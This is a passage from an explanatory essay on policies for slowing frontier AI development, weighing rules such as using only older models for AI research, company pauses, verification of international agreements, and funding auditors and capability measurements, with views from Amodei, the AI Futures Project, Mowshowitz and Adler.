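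Some ways of delaying AI also make sense when forecasts are uncertain. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. If AI is speeding up research dramatically, this rule would slow progress a lot. If AI hardly helps, the rule would change little, so people who disagree about timelines could support it. Compared with rules that reserve most computing power for customers and safety research, it would allow faster progress while AI is weaker and slower progress once AI is stronger. The danger is greater at that later stage, and researchers have more capable AI to help them with safety.

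The main argument against relying on delay is that few people can bring it about. If one company stops for a year while its nearest rival is three months behind, the first dangerous system will be delayed by only about three months. If every American company stops, Chinese companies that are six to twelve months behind may catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly for this reason and partly because of what AI could do for medicine and poverty. The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and fewer discoveries to steal.

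A wider agreement would need proof that everyone was keeping to it. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has suggested arms control treaties as a loose model and says leading companies would need a credible way to show they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine.

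Companies can also recover some of the time lost to a pause, since they might generate training data for later use and their researchers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. A pause also does little good if nobody uses the extra time. After some temporary slowdowns this summer, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to spend that time on serious preventive controls, "which still seem to be missing".

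In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts Amodei's view that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He has also written that he knows of no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived in 2027. If he is right, only delay would help in the scenarios where it arrives earliest, and the few actors who can impose a delay should treat it as more urgent than any other safeguard. They include company leaders, who could adopt a 60-day waiting period now, and the US government, which the AI Futures Project thinks could require companies to slow down with little further preparation.

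Most funders and researchers have no power to slow AI development themselves. They can do more by paying for what a slowdown would need, such as trained auditors, reliable measurements of AI ability and ways to verify how companies use their computing power. This work costs little compared with a pause and would still be useful if strong AI came in 2040, so even someone who expects it to arrive late has good reason to support it.
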